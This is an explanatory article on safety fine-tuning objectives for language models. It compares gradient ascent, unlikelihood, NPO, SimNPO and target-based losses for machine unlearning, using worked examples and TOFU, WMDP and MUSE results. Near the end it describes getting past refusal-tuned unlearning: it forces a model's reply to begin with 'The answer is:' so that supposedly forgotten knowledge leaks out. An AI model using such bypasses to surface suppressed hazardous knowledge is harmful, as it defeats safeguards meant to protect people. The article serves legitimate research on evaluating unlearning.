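# Open-ended penalties and specified endpoints in safety fine-tuning objectives

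## What does it mean for a training objective to have an endpoint?

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model, meant to stop it from producing certain kinds of text or behavior, such as instructions for making a weapon, a private address, or an abusive reply. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps that each improve a score. The formula for that score is the training objective. If lower scores are better, the score is usually called a loss.

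An *open-ended objective* keeps improving as the model moves further from the unwanted behavior, and has no finite optimum. An *endpoint objective* has an optimum that the model can reach and that a developer can describe before training begins, such as "this word comes next 5 percent of the time". A loss can be open-ended even if it has a lower limit and its push on the model weakens as training goes on, though these two properties are easy to confuse with having an endpoint.

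### Probabilities, losses and steps

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The network first computes a real number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are positive and add up to 1, so no finite logit gives a token a probability of exactly 0 or 1. It also follows that a token can lose probability either because its own logit falls or because the logits of other tokens rise, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out.

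The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The text's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of that probability, which equals the sum of its tokens' NLLs. A token with probability 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69, one with probability 0.01 has an NLL of 4.6, and the NLL grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Ordinary training lowers the NLL of text that people wrote.

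Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and each step moves every weight downhill by its slope times a step size. A weight therefore moves further when its slope is steeper and doesn't move when its slope is zero. In safety fine-tuning, gradient ascent reverses this procedure to raise the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of unwanted text.

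Fine-tuning starts from a model that is already good at most things, and developers usually keep a frozen copy, the reference model, for comparison. The standard measure of the difference is the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q, KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outputs drawn from P. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. Suppose the reference model gives a token probability 0.5, the new model gives it 0.01, and both put the remaining probability on a single other token. Then KL(new‖reference) is 0.64 and KL(reference‖new) is 1.61. As the new model's probability for the first token falls toward zero, KL(new‖reference) levels off at 0.69, while KL(reference‖new) grows without bound.

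According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations of the method as of 2026 use a KL penalty toward a reference model, commonly KL(new‖reference). This order heavily penalizes new text that the reference model would almost never produce, but only lightly penalizes the loss of text that it would produce. When a model is trained to imitate a target, minimizing KL(target‖model) tends to spread the model over everything the target does (mode covering), while minimizing KL(model‖target) allows it to concentrate on one thing the target does and omit the rest (mode seeking). Ordinary supervised training on fixed examples minimizes KL(target‖model), up to a constant.

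### Where safety training lowers probabilities

Developers can use machine unlearning, preference training or reinforcement learning to suppress harmful answers. Machine unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, private data or copyrighted text from a model. It uses a forget set of examples the model should lose and usually a retain set on which its performance should not drop. Preference training uses pairs of answers and lowers the probability of the rejected answer relative to the preferred one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training makes those that score badly less likely.

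Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, call all of this "negative learning". Its canonical form minimizes the log-probability of the unwanted output. They write that this objective is "unbounded below and specifies no learning target". The loss can fall without limit, and, as a separate problem, the objective doesn't define where the model should end up.

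### One unwanted token, three losses

An example small enough to work by hand shows the difference between an open-ended penalty and a specified endpoint. Suppose a model's next token is either the unwanted one, with probability p, or something else. If "something else" has a fixed logit of 0 and the unwanted token has a logit of z, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In this example, z is the only weight and starts at 0, where p is 0.5, and the step size is 1.

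Gradient ascent raises −log p, which lowers z by 1 − p at each step. The first steps are 0.50, 0.62 and 0.75, and they grow toward 1 as p falls. After ten steps p is already below 0.0002, which is low enough for most purposes. But the steps continue at nearly full size, and after 100 of them z is near −99 and p is about 10^(−43). The same holds for a full vocabulary. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient on the logits stays bounded away from zero as ascent approaches its maximum, whereas under ordinary descent it shrinks to zero.

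Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced a different loss for the same job, −log(1 − p), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* and called it unlikelihood. They were trying to reduce dull, repetitive text rather than improve safety. When their baseline model always picked the most probable next token, 43 percent of the word sequences they counted in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. They therefore penalized tokens that had already appeared in the context, alongside the usual training on the correct next token. In the one-token example, the unlikelihood loss lowers z by p at each step, so the reductions get smaller as the token becomes less likely. After 100 steps, z is near −4.6 and p is about 1 percent.

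The third loss is cross-entropy to a target probability, here 0.05. It equals −0.05 log p − 0.95 log(1 − p). In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule that the gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is the model's probability minus the target probability. So z falls by p − 0.05 per step and settles at −2.94, where p is 0.05.

| Loss | Change in z per step | z after 10 steps | z after 100 steps | z after 1,000 steps |
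|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on −log p | −(1 − p) | −8.6 | −98.6 | −998.6 |
| Unlikelihood, −log(1 − p) | −p | −2.3 | −4.6 | −6.9 |
| Cross-entropy to 0.05 | −(p − 0.05) | −2.0 | −2.94 | −2.94 |

Unlikelihood and cross-entropy look similar after ten steps, but they differ later in training and when training overshoots. If z starts at −6, p is already below the target of 0.05, so cross-entropy pushes z back up, while the unlikelihood loss pushes it very weakly further down.

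### Lower bound, attainable optimum, fading push

A loss has a *lower bound* if it cannot fall below some fixed number, whatever the state of the model. Gradient ascent minimizes log p, which has no lower bound; it reaches −98.6 after 100 steps and keeps falling. The unlikelihood loss has a lower bound of 0, and cross-entropy to a target of 0.05 has a lower bound of about 0.2, which it reaches when the model matches the target.

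A loss has an *attainable optimum* if some finite setting of the weights achieves its lowest value. Cross-entropy with a target probability of 0.05 reaches its minimum at z = −2.94. The unlikelihood loss has no attainable optimum because its slope in z is p, which is positive at every finite z. Lowering z therefore always reduces the loss, which approaches 0 but never reaches it.

The *push fades* if the slope of the objective shrinks toward zero as training approaches its aim. This happens with unlikelihood and with cross-entropy to a target of 0.05, but not with gradient ascent.

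Unlikelihood has a lower bound and a fading push but no attainable optimum, so it is open-ended by the definition above. This combination is common in machine learning. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analyzed it for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. The loss falls toward zero at a rate of 1/t after t steps, but no finite weights attain zero, and the weights grow like log t throughout training. The table shows the same logarithmic pattern, with each tenfold increase in steps lowering z under unlikelihood by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Soudry and colleagues also proved that the *direction* of the weights converges even though their size does not, so the lack of a finite optimum need not mean disorder. In practice, logarithmic growth is so slow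 that the training budget usually ends the run before the drift matters much. The budget then determines the stopping point, and a run ten times as long would end at a different point.

If a smooth loss has an attainable optimum, it has a lower bound and its slope fades to zero at the optimum. Neither property guarantees an optimum or the other property. The slope of −log(NLL) fades, but the loss has no lower bound; in the one-token example, it takes z to about −14 after 100 steps, and z keeps falling. A loss that isn't smooth can have an optimum without a fading slope. The loss |z + 2.94| has its optimum at −2.94, but its slope has size 1 on both sides, so with a step size of 1, z ends up alternating between −2 and −3.

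*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines "saturating" for unlearning. A loss is token-saturating if the size of its push on an unwanted token's logit is at most some function of the token's probability p that goes to zero as p goes to zero. Unlikelihood meets this definition. Cross-entropy to a target of 0.05 does not, because at very small p its push has size 0.05 and raises the logit. Its push fades near the target instead, wherever the target lies. Saturating in this sense is therefore different from reaching a goal.

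*H2DF* (Yao, 2026) presents an unlearning method whose motto is that forgetting should be "a calibrated region, not an infinite direction". The method estimates a range of NLL values from comparable text that the model did not train on, and steers each forget example toward that range. In one worked illustration, a memorized answer starts at an NLL of 0.4 and the range runs from 1.4 to 2.2. The two-sided version of the loss raises the NLL when it is below the range and lowers it when it is above, so the loss has a minimum at a finite NLL. The one-sided version only raises the NLL. With Yao's smoothing, an example that is already 1.0 above its target still gets about 2 percent of the full upward push. Apart from a small penalty on the weights, the one-sided loss is therefore bounded, fading and open-ended, even though it has a numerical target.

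Whether an objective has an endpoint depends on all of its terms together. Adding the penalty 0.05z² to the gradient-ascent loss in the one-token example makes z settle near −10, where the gradients of the two terms cancel. If ordinary cross-entropy toward a target of 0.05 is added to the unlikelihood loss with equal weight, the change per step becomes −(2p − 0.05), which is zero at p = 0.025. A KL penalty toward a reference model can likewise give a reward-maximizing objective a finite optimum. However, an objective can have an optimum that no developer chose. In a real network, nobody can tell from the strength of a weight penalty what the model will say once training converges.

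Targets of exactly 0 or 1 are a borderline case. Singh and colleagues train the model to answer forget-set questions with the string "No idea", which means a target probability of 1 for each token of that string. Softmax cannot produce a 1 from finite logits, so the model cannot reach the optimum, just as it cannot with unlikelihood. It still seems reasonable to count such a target as an endpoint, because it fixes the whole output distribution in advance and training can come very close to it. Unlikelihood sets a target for only one token and leaves open which other tokens gain the probability it loses. In the two-outcome example that probability has only one place to go, but in a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens, most of the distribution is left unspecified.

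### Shared weights

In the example, z was the only weight, and nothing else depended on it. In a real model, the same weights serve every prompt. Suppose the logit of some harmless token on another prompt is z/2, so that the token starts at probability 0.5. By the time cross-entropy has brought the unwanted token to its target of 0.05, the harmless token has dropped to 0.19, and no term in the loss measures that change. Gradient ascent would have taken the harmless token's logit to −49, so the endpoint limits the damage here but does not prevent it. With a stronger coupling, say 3z, the harmless token would fall to about 0.00015 even though the unwanted token stopped exactly at its target.

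*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, sets out the general formula, which earlier work on learning dynamics supplied. To a first approximation, one training step on a prompt changes the log-probabilities on another prompt by the step size times a product of three factors:

- the slope of the loss with respect to the logits on the trained prompt;
- a kernel that measures how far the same weights control the logits on both prompts;
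- a softmax term for the other prompt, which keeps its probabilities adding up to 1.

The choice of loss directly sets only the slope. Bounding the slope does not bound the kernel, which depends on the network and on how similarly it treats the prompts. Yao concedes that H2DF's bounded coefficient likewise does not bound how strongly an example's NLL responds to changes in the weights.

The side effects can be large and can reverse during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops this analysis, tracked 500 training prompts while small open models, most of them under 3 billion parameters, learned a preferred answer to each. Rephrasings of the preferred answer first became more probable because they resembled it, then less probable as that effect weakened and the preferred answer took up more of the total probability. Ungrammatical strings, which resemble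 the answer very little, became less probable throughout. Answers to other training questions kept gaining probability on prompts where they made no sense. All of this happened under ordinary supervised training, whose loss has a lower bound and whose updates shrink as the loss approaches it.

Training a model to stop refusing requests in one domain can also reduce refusals in others. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports experiments that trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests in either cybersecurity or safety, then measured refusals across seven domains. Refusals also fell in domains outside the training, such as bias, and the safety intervention spread further than the cybersecurity one. Concepts with more similar representations in the early layers were more susceptible, as the kernel term would suggest. Adding a cross-entropy loss on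 a small amount of retain data from the affected domains restored most of the lost refusals, and in some cases all of them, by giving those domains their own target.

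## What happens when training maximizes the loss on unwanted text?

Lowering the NLL of a text teaches it to a model, so gradient ascent raises the NLL to try to make the model forget the text. Developers can reuse the optimizer and most of the code from ordinary training, and they don't need replacement answers or human labels. Many early unlearning methods for language models used gradient ascent. But it usually ruins the model when used alone, and *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes it among its baselines only as a "lower-bound reference".

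As the one-token example showed, gradient ascent pushes down an unwanted token's logit with a force of 1 − p, which approaches 1 as the model forgets the token. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) derive a similar result for a linear classifier. After the model has forgotten an example, each further step still moves the weights for that class by almost the step size times the input vector. They attribute what they call catastrophic collapse to this constant movement.

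Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, describe the same problem in terms of the gradient of log p. This is the gradient of p divided by p, so the tokens that the model has already forgotten get the largest multiplier. (For the token's own logit, the gradient of p is p(1 − p), and the division leaves 1 − p.) To estimate the harm to performance on other data, they took the dot product of the ascent gradient with the gradient of the loss on that data. In a run of about 60 steps on Llama-2-7B, the estimated harm on data the model should keep followed the same curve as the forgetting, at a similar or greater size. Much of this harm came between steps 20 and 40.

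Garg and colleagues extend their logit-gradient result, described above, to the weights of a multilayer network. If ascent drives the NLL to infinity, some logits must go to infinity too. The logits are the last layer's weights times the activations that enter that layer. Garg and colleagues prove that if these activations stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit. If the activations don't stay bounded, the gradients on those weights grow without limit along some sequence of steps, because each gradient multiplies a large activation by a logit gradient that does not shrink to zero. A second theorem extends the instability to earlier layers. Real runs stop long before infinity, so these theorems show that training moves toward instability but not when it will break down.

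### TOFU, and the collapse in practice

Much of the experimental evidence comes from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues released in 2024. It contains profiles of 200 fictitious authors, written by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. In the standard tasks, a model fine-tuned on all 200 authors must forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of them, called the forget set. Because these authors don't appear in any model's pretraining data, researchers can fine-tune a second model, the retrained model, on only the remaining authors to show how a model behaves if it was never trained on the forget set.

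One of TOFU's two main scores is *forget quality*. It uses a "truth ratio" for each forget question, which compares the probability the model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a correct one. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the retrained model. A value near 1 means the test detects almost no difference between the two models, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A model can therefore score poorly by forgetting too much as well as too little.

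*Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine scores: overlap with the correct answer, probability of the correct answer, and truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. A zero on any one score makes the utility zero, so a utility of 0 is a bad sign but doesn't mean that all nine scores are zero.

Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes over the forget set. When the model had to forget 1 percent of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell steeply. At 5 and 10 percent, it peaked below 0.05 and then dropped by many orders of magnitude. When asked who the first president of the United States was, the model repeated "narr narr narr" endlessly.

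The early peak makes sense if the forget set's NLL rises to the retrained model's level and then past it. A developer could try to stop at the peak, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in how the right stopping time varied from case to case. Finding the peak with TOFU's score also requires a retrained model, and a developer who had one wouldn't need unlearning. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer runs on 5 percent of TOFU, where forget quality rose, utility suddenly dropped, and forget quality then collapsed too.

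### What a retain term repairs

The obvious remedy is to add ordinary training on the retain set, a combination known as gradient difference or GradDiff. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on 5 percent of TOFU. Gradient ascent alone left a utility of 0.00 and a forget quality of about 2 × 10^(−9). GradDiff brought utility back to 0.56, close to the original model's 0.62, but forget quality was still only about 4 × 10^(−9). The probability of the correct answer on the retained authors also halved, from 0.99 to 0.49, even though the retain term trains on those answers.

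Zhang and colleagues' sample answers show the same split. With a retain loss, the model correctly named the genre of a retained author. It also correctly answered a question about the presidency, which was in neither set, but then trailed off into "narrated by narrative narrator". On a question about a forgotten author, it produced the same gibberish as plain ascent. This is expected, because a retain loss only measures outputs on retain prompts. The loss does not penalize a weight change that makes a forgotten answer less probable and leaves the retained answers unchanged.

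Even with a retain term, the model can lose its utility. Wang and colleagues combined gradient ascent with a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs on the retain data close to the original ones. Llama-2-7B's utility was 0.54 after forgetting 1 percent of TOFU, but zero after forgetting 5 or 10 percent.

Whether the sum of the two losses has an optimum depends on their relative weights. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, solve the case of linear regression with squared loss, where each loss is a bowl-shaped function of the model's parameters. GradDiff subtracts ρ times the forget loss from the retain loss, which includes a small penalty on the parameters. The result has a finite minimum if the retain loss curves more steeply than ρ times the forget loss in every direction. Above some value of ρ, this condition fails and the objective becomes open-ended.

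Zhao and colleagues also found a problem below that value. With ρ = 0 the optimum is exactly the retrained model, so any positive ρ moves the optimum away from the model that unlearning is supposed to imitate, unless the retrained model already fits the forget examples perfectly. A small ρ keeps the distance small. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), the solutions with a retain term and a small ρ lay within a KL divergence of 10^(−5) of the retrained model, while pure ascent ended 0.7 to 3 away. But they searched for these solutions starting from the retrained model, and they warn that a run from the original model can end up somewhere else.

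Choosing ρ in a language model is mostly trial and error. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that GradDiff can be unstable and needs careful tuning. Tuning gave a forget-term weight of 0.01 for a set of books, 0.4 for TOFU and 1 for a set of news articles. Step size also matters. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a variant that balances the two gradients, sets its learning rate automatically, and achieves 40 percent higher utility on TOFU than standard GradDiff at comparable forgetting.

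### Bounding the weights instead of the loss

Garg and colleagues keep gradient ascent but limit how much it can change the weights. They start from LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices. Ordinary LoRA with GradDiff failed badly. On the small model Phi-1.5, the size of the gradients reached 10^5 within 1,000 steps, despite the retain term. Garg and colleagues pass every entry of the added matrix through a bounded function, either tanh or a sine, so that no entry can exceed a fixed size. They do this only in the feedforward layers, where the growth was worst. With the sine, the size of the gradients stayed between 10 and 100.

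On 10 percent of TOFU, the sine version reached a forget quality of 0.94 and kept utility at 0.52, the same as before unlearning. Ordinary LoRA had a forget quality of about 10^(−15) and a utility of 0.28. Garg and colleagues also list a baseline that leaves the adapters unbounded and trains the model toward maximum entropy on the forget set, meaning an even spread of probability over all tokens. It reached a forget quality of 0.79 and a utility of 0.52, so changing the objective worked nearly as well as bounding the weights. The sine version did more damage on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books, where the score for retained knowledge of the news fell from 55 to 42.

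If only the bounded adapters are trained, the forget loss can't rise forever. The range of the sine function sets the limit, but no one can say in advance what the model will answer at that limit.

### Preference training without a preferred answer

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), which replaces gradient ascent with a different loss. They derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training whose loss compares how far the model has moved from the reference model on a preferred answer and on a rejected one. A forget set has only rejected answers, so they deleted the preferred answer's term.

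Let r be the probability that the new model gives to a forget answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. At the start of training r is 1. The loss for one answer is

(2/b) · log(1 + r^b),

where b is a positive number that the developer chooses. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, this would be 2 log r, which is gradient ascent apart from a factor of 2 and a constant. With the 1, the loss can't fall below zero.

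Differentiating the loss with respect to log r gives the weight

W = 2r^b / (r^b + 1).

The NPO gradient for an answer is W times the gradient-ascent gradient. At r = 1, W is 1 for any b, so the first NPO step is the same as a gradient-ascent step. W falls as r falls, at a rate that depends on b. When an answer has become a hundred times less probable than it was, W is 0.77 for b = 0.1 and 0.02 for b = 1. As b approaches zero, r^b approaches 1 for any fixed r, so W approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

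The one-token example from the previous section shows how much b matters. The token starts at probability 0.5 with a logit z of 0, and each NPO step now lowers z by W(1 − p). The logit, rounded to whole numbers, moves as follows.

| Loss | z after 10 steps | z after 100 steps | z after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −9 | −99 | −999 |
| NPO, b = 0.1 | −7 | −30 | −53 |
| NPO, b = 1 | −3 | −6 | −8 |

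For the first ten steps, NPO with b = 0.1 behaves almost the same as gradient ascent, which matters for short runs, but the two later diverge. With b = 1, each tenfold increase in steps eventually lowers z by about 2.3, as with unlikelihood. With b = 0.1, the drop is about 23, because the logarithm is multiplied by 1/b. After 1,000 steps at b = 0.1, the token's probability has fallen to about 10^(−23), even though the loss has a lower bound and its gradient shrinks during training.

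### The divergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this pattern for logistic regression with two classes. They assume that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the input vectors are nearly orthogonal, so that a step on one example barely affects the others. In effect, each example is its own copy of the one-token problem. They measure distance by how far the logits on the forget examples have moved from their starting values. With n forget examples, step size η and t steps of plain gradient descent on each loss, the distance is

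- for gradient ascent, between two constant multiples of ηt/√n;
- for NPO with η at most 1, a constant times √n · log(1 + c·ηt/n), where c lies between two constants.

The distance grows linearly for gradient ascent and logarithmically for NPO, a rate that Zhang and colleagues describe as exponentially slower. The constants depend on the sizes of the inputs and the initial weights, and NPO's also depend on b.

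The theorem that shows NPO drifts slowly also shows that it never stops drifting, because the lower bound grows without limit too. Zhang and colleagues accept this, writing that some divergence is "necessary and perhaps unavoidable" if the aim is to reverse training. NPO is open-ended by the definitions used here, because its loss approaches zero only as r approaches zero, and no finite logits give r = 0. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), which sorts forgetting losses into divergence-based and convergence-based ones, describes NPO as gradient ascent "with adaptive gradient scaling", which seems right.

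The theorem leaves out most of what makes language models hard to edit. It has no retain set or hidden layers, and near-orthogonality removes interference between examples. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. If the gradient shrank equally on all examples, this division would cancel part of the shrinkage. But it preserves the relative weights of different forget examples, and of the forget and retain losses. I expect much of NPO's practical benefit to come from this weighting.

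### NPO on TOFU

In the 2024 experiments, forget quality under NPO rose over several passes and then levelled off, as its designers had hoped, whereas under gradient ascent it peaked and then collapsed. The learning rate declined steadily after the first pass, which helps any curve flatten, but both methods used the same schedule. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the authors, three variants of NPO came close to perfect forget quality. At 5 percent, only NPO methods achieved a forget quality above 0.05. At 10 percent, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility.

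The answers were also readable. When asked about the parents of an author it had been trained to forget, the model said they were a blacksmith and a midwife, but they were an occupational therapist and a meteorologist. A model retrained without that author's data would also have to guess, so TOFU counts this as success. In a medical or legal setting, a fluent false answer could be worse than a refusal.

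The retain loss accounts for a good part of NPO's success. On the 10 percent task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, so the resulting answers resemble those of a retrained model. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 lowered forget quality.

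They then tried to forget much more. NPO with a retain loss was the only method above 0.05 when forgetting 20 or 30 percent of the authors. At 50 percent, it fell to about 0.001 with the default weights. With the retain weight tuned to 5 for forgetting 50 percent and 12 for forgetting 90 percent, it passed 0.05 on both tasks and kept utility above 0.55. Slowing the drift made a far larger range of tasks feasible, but the developer still had to tune the retain weight for each one.

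### SimNPO and the choice of b

Fan and colleagues, who include several of NPO's inventors, argue that the reference model is the wrong baseline. NPO pushes each answer's probability away from its starting value, however well the model had memorized the answer. Because r starts at 1 for every answer, W is close to 1 throughout the first pass, when NPO behaves like gradient ascent and does much of its damage to utility. Long answers contribute more tokens to these early updates. On the 5 percent task, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half.

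Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and corrects for length. Let m be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to an answer's tokens, and L the number of tokens. With the optional margin term set to zero, SimNPO multiplies the gradient-ascent gradient by

(1/L) · 2m^b / (1 + m^b).

SimNPO gives a small weight to an already improbable answer from the first training step, and it gives long answers less weight than short ones. Its loss still has a lower bound of zero that no finite logits reach, so SimNPO is as open-ended as NPO. As b approaches zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each answer's loss divided by the answer's length.

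Fan and colleagues report that in tests of forgetting 5 percent of TOFU, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO reached 0.79, with almost equal utility (0.58 and 0.57). The methods differed more on the books in MUSE, where the score for retained knowledge fell from 67 to 48 with SimNPO, 24 with NPO and nearly 0 with GradDiff.

It's less clear that removing the reference model explains the improvement. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, where the task was to forget one digit. SimNPO stayed much closer to the retrained model than NPO did, but each method ran with its default b, which was 2.5 for SimNPO and 0.1 for NPO. At b = 2.5, the weights on the forget loss fell to about 10^(−4) near the retrained model, which in practice switched that loss off. At b = 0.1, they stayed near full size, and NPO behaved like GradDiff. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two values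 of b, the behavior swapped too. This result from a small image classifier may not carry over to language models, but comparing the two losses at different values of b can't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of b.

### Does the advantage hold?

Later experiments mostly confirm that NPO is steadier than gradient ascent, though they give less support to the idea that it solves the problem. In the 2026 runs of *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, NPO held up longer than the ascent methods, but its forget quality declined toward the end of training and its loss of utility was serious.

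Wang and colleagues measured extraction strength, which is how much of an answer a model can complete from a short beginning. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.83 on the retained authors. After forgetting 10 percent of TOFU with NPO and a KL penalty, it scored 0.13 on them and 0.14 on the forgotten authors, so its recall of both groups had fallen about equally.

Wang and colleagues got better results on this measure with gradient ascent by multiplying each token's gradient by a power of the token's current probability, p. This weighted version scored 0.66 on the retained authors and 0.03 on the forgotten ones. With a power of 1, the gradient on the token's logit would have size p(1 − p), which is almost the same as in unlikelihood training when p is small. The reference model and the link to preference training therefore don't seem essential, since a penalty that weakens as each token's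 probability falls can do as well or better. On forget quality, NPO scored higher than the weighted version, though both were far below 0.05. Wang and colleagues take the disagreement as a reason to doubt the metrics.

One problem with NPO is that it assigns a single weight to a whole answer. If every token in a 40-token answer becomes half as probable, r is about 10^(−12), and with b = 0.1 the weight falls to 0.12. With the same change per token in a 5-token answer, the weight is still 0.83. The 40-token answer would also have a weight of 0.12 if a single name became 10^12 times less probable and the other 39 tokens didn't change. *CALIBURN* (2026) criticizes both NPO and SimNPO because their weights can't adjust the loss token by token.

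How far the drift goes in practice can be read from perplexity, which is e raised to the average NLL per token. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) tried three ways of composing the training data for each loss. Perplexity on the forget data started at 39. Under gradient ascent it ended between 10^82 and 10^90, an NLL of roughly 190 to 210 per token. Under NPO it ended between about 10^18 and 10^22, an NLL of roughly 42 to 52. NPO was far more moderate, yet a model that guessed evenly among a hundred thousand tokens would have an NLL of only 11.5. (Without these changes to the data, plain ascent reached a perplexity of about 660,000, and plain NPO left the model where it started.)

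Tests on hazardous knowledge are harsher than TOFU. *Unlearners Can Lie* groups NPO and SimNPO with gradient ascent and finds that models trained with these methods lose much of their general knowledge and tend to repeat abnormal tokens. Some models appeared to admit ignorance, because they often picked "I don't know" on multiple-choice questions that offered it. The experimenters then replaced that choice with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, and also shuffled the choices. With shuffling, the high rates of picking that choice fell toward chance, because the models had been choosing a position on the list.

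*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) tested eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials each, and combined scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO ranked first with 0.53, while NPO scored 0.15 and GradDiff 0.009. NPO kept 0.99 of the model's utility, so collapse doesn't explain its low rank. On the forgetting score, where higher means less remaining knowledge, the retrained model scored 0.31, SimNPO 0.32, NPO 0.52 and GradDiff 0.97. NPO and GradDiff retained less knowledge than the retrained model, and their privacy scores, which reward similarity to it, were close to zero.

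The tuning may have encouraged the overshoot, because it could reward forgetting and utility but not privacy, which requires a retrained model to measure. Dorna and colleagues also point out that the ranking changes a good deal with the scoring scheme. Still, they conclude from the overshoot that it is crucial to detect when a model has returned to its "default" state and to stop there, but none of the losses in this family specifies that state.

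## What endpoint can a forgetting objective aim at?

The ideal endpoint is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls reaching this endpoint exact unlearning. Unlearning changes a model's predictions mostly at the few tokens that carry the knowledge, such as a name or a date, so *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) aims to match the retrained model's distribution only at those positions.

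Retraining a large model for every deletion request would be far too expensive, so developers have to approximate the retrained model without seeing it. Ji, Liu and colleagues, in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the right target distribution could come only from the model that unlearning is supposed to produce. Even a retrained model would be an imperfect target. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, point out that training is partly random, so two retrained models can differ substantially, and that a model can sometimes infer unwanted information from other data. Matching a retrained model that could still infer a dangerous procedure would not improve safety.

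How hard the endpoint is to reach also depends on how the model learned the unwanted facts. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, proves that if fine-tuning added the facts, subtracting the fine-tuning update restores the earlier model, which lacks them and has all its general ability. If the facts came from pretraining, no earlier model has that ability without the facts. For this case, the paper proves a lower bound on how far the weights must move. If the model's score on the facts is above the permitted threshold by g, and moving the weights a distance d changes that score by at most Kd, successful unlearning must move the weights by at least g/K. Under further assumptions, this move reduces some of the ability the model should retain. Models learn about TOFU's fictitious authors through fine-tuning, so good results on TOFU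 may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

For hazardous knowledge, researchers often settle for a target they can state without retraining a model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, each with four options. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk note in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) that a model that has forgotten the material should get 25 percent right by guessing. This target sets the model's accuracy on the test but doesn't specify what it should write in response to an open question.

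### A fixed refusal

The easiest target text to specify is "I don't know". A developer can use ordinary cross-entropy to train the model to give this answer to every forget question. When training converges, the model refuses these questions. But it may refuse only questions that resemble the training questions, or it may keep the knowledge and just stop including it in its answers.

Singh and colleagues test for this by asking each question in several paraphrases, with and without other questions before it, and counting it as forgotten only if every answer is wrong. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, the original model answered 79 percent of the questions correctly at least once, and refusal tuning lowered that only to 75 percent. Scholten and colleagues bypassed refusals more directly by forcing the model's reply to begin with "The answer is:". The refusal-tuned model then leaked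 much of what it had seemed to forget.

Singh and colleagues' own method, JensUn, also aims at a refusal ("No idea") but measures the distance to it differently. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between distributions P and Q is

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q.

Because M is an equal mixture of P and Q, the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, even when P and Q don't overlap. KL(target‖model) has no upper limit.

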